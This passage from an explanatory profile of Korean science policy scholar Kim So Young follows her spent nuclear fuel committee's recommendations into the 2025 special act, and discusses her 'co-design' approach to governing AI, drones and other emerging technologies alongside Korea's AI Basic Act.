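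On 18 March 2021 Kim's committee published its final recommendations, which drew on both consultations, expert reviews and legal advice from four institutions. Joo's *Review Committee Recommends Establishing a Special Act and Independent Administrative Committee* lists the main ones. The committee wanted a special act on spent fuel and an independent administrative body to run the policy. It gave priority to the single-site plan but asked the government to consider alternatives. It also wanted clearer rules on storage at the plants and support for the surrounding regions. It recommended that the government be able to go back a stage in the disposal project and that later generations be able to retrieve the fuel.

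The call for an independent body partly supported Jeong's complaint. He had wanted the consultation itself moved out of the ministry, and the committee, which continued without him, concluded that the existing system could not handle the policy. Kim said that much of the advice needed legislation and urged the government and the National Assembly to act on it together.

### From the advice to the law

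The government took up several points that December in its second basic plan for high-level waste, the legal category for the most radioactive material. Kwon reported in *Mandatory Resident Voting for Spent Nuclear Fuel Site Selection* that the plan promised a special act, an independent body and a mandatory local referendum before any site could go ahead. The 2016 plan had called only for residents' "confirmation", without saying how they would give it.

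Parliament passed the act in February 2025. The table compares the 2021 advice with the position since then.

| Advice of March 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Special act on spent fuel | In force since 26 September 2025 |
| Independent administrative body | A nine-member committee since October 2025, under the prime minister's policy coordination office |
| Interim store and repository, preferably on one site | The government aims to open the store by 2050 and the repository by 2060 |
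| Rules and local support for storage at plants | The act requires both local consultation and support measures |
| Power to reverse decisions | The new committee's chair wants to let local governments withdraw their applications |

Kim's committee doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government had already sent parliament a bill on site selection in 2016, and the final act needed long negotiations between the parties. The new body is not a full government agency, though it must consider becoming one within its five-year term. The right to withdraw an application covers only the start of the process, whereas the 2021 advice covered every stage of the disposal project.

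The rules for plant storage partly meet the complaints from Wolseong. Operators must remove the fuel as soon as an interim store is ready, and can't bring in fuel from other plants. But the duty to consult covers only municipalities with land within five kilometres of the new storage, according to Asia Economy's *High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Committee Established*. The local and environmental members had wanted a wider zone in 2018. Kang Min-gu reported on the news site Edaily in February 2025 that the nuclear industry was concerned that limits on storage capacity would stop reactors from running beyond their original licences.

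The new committee's first chair is Kim Hyun-kwon, a former member of parliament and farmer, whose limited experience in energy drew criticism. The National Assembly's four nominees completed the committee in April 2026. That month, Kim Hyun-kwon told The Asia Business Daily that including people with different perspectives and interests would reduce the project's risks. That view is closer to what Jeong had asked for than to the neutral panel of 2019. The committee plans to invite applications from local governments in 2027, and choosing a site could take 10 to 13 years. It has much less time to arrange new storage at the plants, because the pools at Hanbit, Hanul and Kori will fill up in 2030, 2031 and 2032.

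## What has she said about governing AI and other emerging technologies?

Kim's best-documented view on AI is that governments should work out the rules for a risky technology while engineers are still developing it. She presented this idea in a 2019 lecture in Singapore and soon became head of a KAIST centre that planned to test new kinds of technology policy in Korea. Most of her available statements on the subject date from 2019 and 2020, several years before Korea's general AI law came into force.

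### Designing the technology and the rules together

Kim gave the lecture at the National University of Singapore's Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR). According to IPUR's short summary, *Co-designing technology and policy for high-risk technologies* (2019), she covered AI, robotics, self-driving vehicles, drones, blockchain and virtual reality. She looked at how popular media and policy documents portray these technologies, and at the public's mixed feelings about the riskier ones. She then introduced "co-design" of technology and policy, an approach the World Economic Forum pioneered.

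Regulators usually respond after a product is on sale and something goes wrong. Under co-design, developers and officials work on the product and its rules at the same time, while both are still easy to change. For example, if a regulator plans to ban drone flights over towns, a company building a delivery drone could add a parachute, and the regulator could then allow flights by drones that have one. Kim also discussed "agile governance", which means revising rules as evidence comes in.

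In December 2020, Kim described Rwanda's drone rules at a conference on technologies to combat COVID-19. In her slides, *Roles of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Inclusive Growth during the Pandemic*, she reported that Rwanda had worked with the Forum from 2017 on rules for all classes of drones, and that its cabinet approved them in 2018. The rules were "performance-based", meaning that they set the level of safety a flight has to reach and let the operator decide how to reach it. Kim didn't call Rwanda's work with the Forum co-design in the slides, but it fits the description. By May 2019, drones from the company Zipline made more than 60 per cent of blood deliveries outside the capital. That figure shows that Rwanda used drones widely, but not how much the rules contributed or how safe the flights were.

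### Why she started from AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kim said the world's debate about information technology changed with this "shock". Digital technologies had already contributed to globalisation and the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. But in IPUR's summary, the newer technologies cast doubt on human control, which people had taken for granted since the start of the modern era. One plausible reason for the distinction is that the Arab Spring protesters used phones and social networks to carry out their own decisions, whereas AlphaGo chose its own moves.

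The date probably fits Korea better than the rest of the world, since the match took place in Seoul and a Korean lost it. In the timeline in her 2020 slides, Kim put AlphaGo just after the Davos meeting of January 2016 and before a series of new institutions, including a presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in October 2017. Even in Korea, the match may have convinced officials that AI was important well before it made them worry about controlling it. The government's first response focused mostly on growth. Ministries issued a plan for an "intelligent information society" in December 2016 and ethics guidelines in 2018, but worried more about holding back the industry than about harm from AI.

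Kim's claim, as IPUR summarised it, concerns what people believe about control, not whether control has been lost. Her interest in the media suits that claim because few people have first-hand knowledge of these technologies. But public anxiety doesn't show how dangerous a technology is. People could worry too much about drones and too little about software that screens job applications.

Kim seems to have had some doubts about the label "emerging" too. Under the heading "(Perpetually) Emerging Technologies", her 2020 slides compare the Forum's lists of emerging technologies for 2019 and 2020. Each list has ten entries, and none appears on both, so co-designing rules for everything on such lists would mean ten new projects a year.

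### Does the argument work?

The case for co-design can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Technologies such as AI raise serious doubts about whether people can control them.
2. Nobody can be sure of their uses and risks during development.
3. Once a technology is in wide use, changing it is slow and expensive.
4. Developers and policymakers can deal with the uncertainty better together than separately.
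5. They should therefore design the technology and its rules at the same time.

The argument depends on late changes being difficult, although IPUR's summary doesn't mention this. If they were easy, governments could wait until the risks were clear.

The uncertainty that makes co-design attractive also makes it difficult. A technology is easiest to change when people know least about the harm it will do, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Drones are a fairly easy case because everyone knows in advance that they can fall or hit something, and a regulator can ground them. Chatbots are harder because their developers can't foresee everything that users will type. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) mentions the Korean chatbot iLuda, whose abusive language in 2021 led to its suspension within two weeks of its launch. Officials on the design team might have asked for more testing,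 but they would have had to guess which conversations to test.

Agile governance is a partial answer because it lets officials correct rules that turn out to be wrong, but it works best when the product can change too. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Decisions made before release matter much more for such models, and officials have to make them with the least evidence.

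Another example from Kim's slides shows more clearly what policymakers could add. During the pandemic, engineers used Bluetooth signals between phones to detect whether someone had been too close to an infected person for too long. Signal strength is a poor guide to distance because it also depends on where people carry their phones and what stands between them, so researchers were using machine learning to improve the estimates. Kim presented this as a technical problem, but it also involves a policy choice. Making the detector more sensitive catches more real contacts but also alerts more people who were never at risk. Unless health officials take part in the design, engineers will make that choice by themselves.

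It is less clear who else should take part, and IPUR's summary doesn't say whom Kim wanted to include. Companies know their technology best, but they also gain from lenient rules, and an official who has spent two years helping to design a product may find it hard to reject. Kim wrote at the end of her 2020 slides that what matters about a technology is "how it is used and by whom", not when or how someone invents it. This is a good reason to involve users, although she didn't draw that conclusion in the slides. Some people may refuse an invitation, as Kim found in 2020 when opponents boycotted the spent fuel review.

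### The Fourth Industrial Revolution centre

KAIST's cooperation with the Forum predates the centre Kim directed. In July 2017 the university opened a smaller unit, the Fourth Industrial Revolution Intelligence Center, to follow new technologies and study how to govern them. KAIST listed Kim as the unit's contact. That October the unit and the Forum held a round table on jobs and inclusive growth, which led to an agreement to run pilot projects in areas such as blockchain and precision medicine (treatment tailored to each patient).

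President Moon Jae-in and Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, agreed on wider cooperation in April 2018. On 10 December 2019, KAIST opened the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution as an affiliate of the Forum's centre on the subject. Kim was appointed its head early in 2020, according to a staff notice by Jeong Il-woong in Asia Economy.

The centre's tasks included research, policy seminars for lawmakers and officials, and pilots of new rules with the Forum and the Korean government. KAIST wrote that it wanted to shift national policy "to focus not just on regulation but also promotion". That was a strange priority for AI, because Korean policy already favoured promotion. KAIST doesn't name any set of rules that the centre completed or give results for the blockchain and medicine pilots, so it is hard to tell whether co-design worked in Korea.

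The clearest output from Kim's time as director is a conference, "Risk Index 2020: COVID-19 Crisis and Brave New World", which the centre organised with the National University of Singapore. IPUR had run the event every year since 2018 to help policymakers and the public understand global risks. Hwang (2020), in *'COVID-19 and Brave New World' Highlighted at KAIST on the 29th*, lists sessions on the pandemic's effects on digital innovation, education and work. Speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who discussed China's response, and the Singapore economist Danny Quah. Kim hoped the conference would help Asian countries cooperate closely on the pandemic and global governance.

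In December 2020 she sounded more optimistic about technology than she did in IPUR's summary of the 2019 lecture. In her slides, she compared the pandemic to the Second World War, which she said had opened an age of science and technology, and credited new technologies with keeping supply chains open and speeding up vaccine development. She also cited an estimate by the Forum and the consultancy PwC that technology already in use could help meet more than 70 per cent of the targets in the United Nations' development goals. She may not have changed her mind, since IPUR studies risk and the organisers of the 2020 conference wanted to hear how technology could help.

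Kim had two other roles in this field at about the same time, on the World Economic Forum's council and as chair or co-chair of the Fourth Industrial Revolution network of the Korea Federation of Science and Technology Societies. GESDA describes her as the network's chair, while the research database RndCircle lists her as co-chair from January 2017 to December 2019. RndCircle's dates may be unreliable because its entry for Kim mixes in other people's careers. It dates her council term from November 2016 to October 2018, whereas her academy entry gives August 2016 to August 2018. On either set of dates, she was a council member when KAIST and the Forum signed their first agreement. No report under her name is known from either role.

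### Newspaper columns and a book for the president

According to RndCircle, Kim also contributed regularly to Asia Economy's "Chungmuro Column" from August 2013 to March 2016, and to "Science Odyssey" (과학 오디세이), a series in the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, from April to December 2016. She started writing for "Science Odyssey" a month after AlphaGo's victory, so it may contain her first reactions, but the dates alone don't show that she wrote about AI.

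In 2021, the year before a presidential election, KAIST published *Ten Science Questions for the President* (대통령을 위한 열 가지 과학 질문), a Korean book that Kim wrote with four STP students and graduates. KAIST's student pages give the title and authors but not the questions, so it is unclear whether any concern AI. At least two of the co-authors had worked on robots. Kang Mi-ryang had studied how disabled people and engineers develop walking robots together, and Kim Sung-eun had helped to study a robot used in dementia-prevention classes. Sung Doo-hyun and Lee Seul-gi had written about the philosophy of science and the history of pesticide poisoning. Kim So Young is listed last of the five authors, and the questions may reflect the younger authors' interests as much as hers.

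### The AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act aims to promote the AI industry and protect people from the technology's risks. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies have extra duties if they use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. They have to disclose that they use it, publish their plans for reducing risks and protecting users, and give contact details for the people who supervise it.

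Companies say that the Act's definition of high-impact AI is vague and that small firms have the same duties as large ones. Lee cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply. Civil society groups say that the Act requires paperwork without making AI systems safe. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Lee gives the example of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such an image but wouldn't protect the person in it, although a separate law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them.

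Kim has made no known statement on the Act, and none from 2025 or 2026 on AI in research, AI talent or national AI spending, though she may have discussed these subjects in the Korean press.

The Act is still a useful test of co-design and agile governance. The science ministry has to decide which systems are high-impact based on how widely people use them and how severe and frequent the risks are. It published the first draft of its detailed rules in September 2025, less than five months before the Act took effect, so companies had little time to adapt their products. The year without fines gives the ministry a chance to revise the rules, as agile governance recommends, but officials will learn little from it unless they collect evidence of harm. Lee wants the ministry to define high-impact AI separately for each use, with help from other ministries and private organisations. That would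 bring in more knowledge, but the government would again have to decide which organisations to include.

In February 2026, Kim was one of several KAIST researchers who presented Korean work on AI governance at a summit in New York, held by KAIST and New York University. She is a member of the KAIST centre that co-hosted it. KAIST (2026) reported that 60 experts from universities, companies and civil society, including staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, agreed on recommendations through discussion and voting. About 450 people attended the public session on the second day. The report doesn't quote Kim or specify which recommendations she supported.

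One working group looked at existing regulators as models for AI oversight, including the US agencies that approve medicines and aircraft. These agencies talk to companies during development, but they make the final decision and can refuse approval. Co-design could work alongside a regulator like that, as long as the officials who help a company design its product don't also decide whether to approve it.
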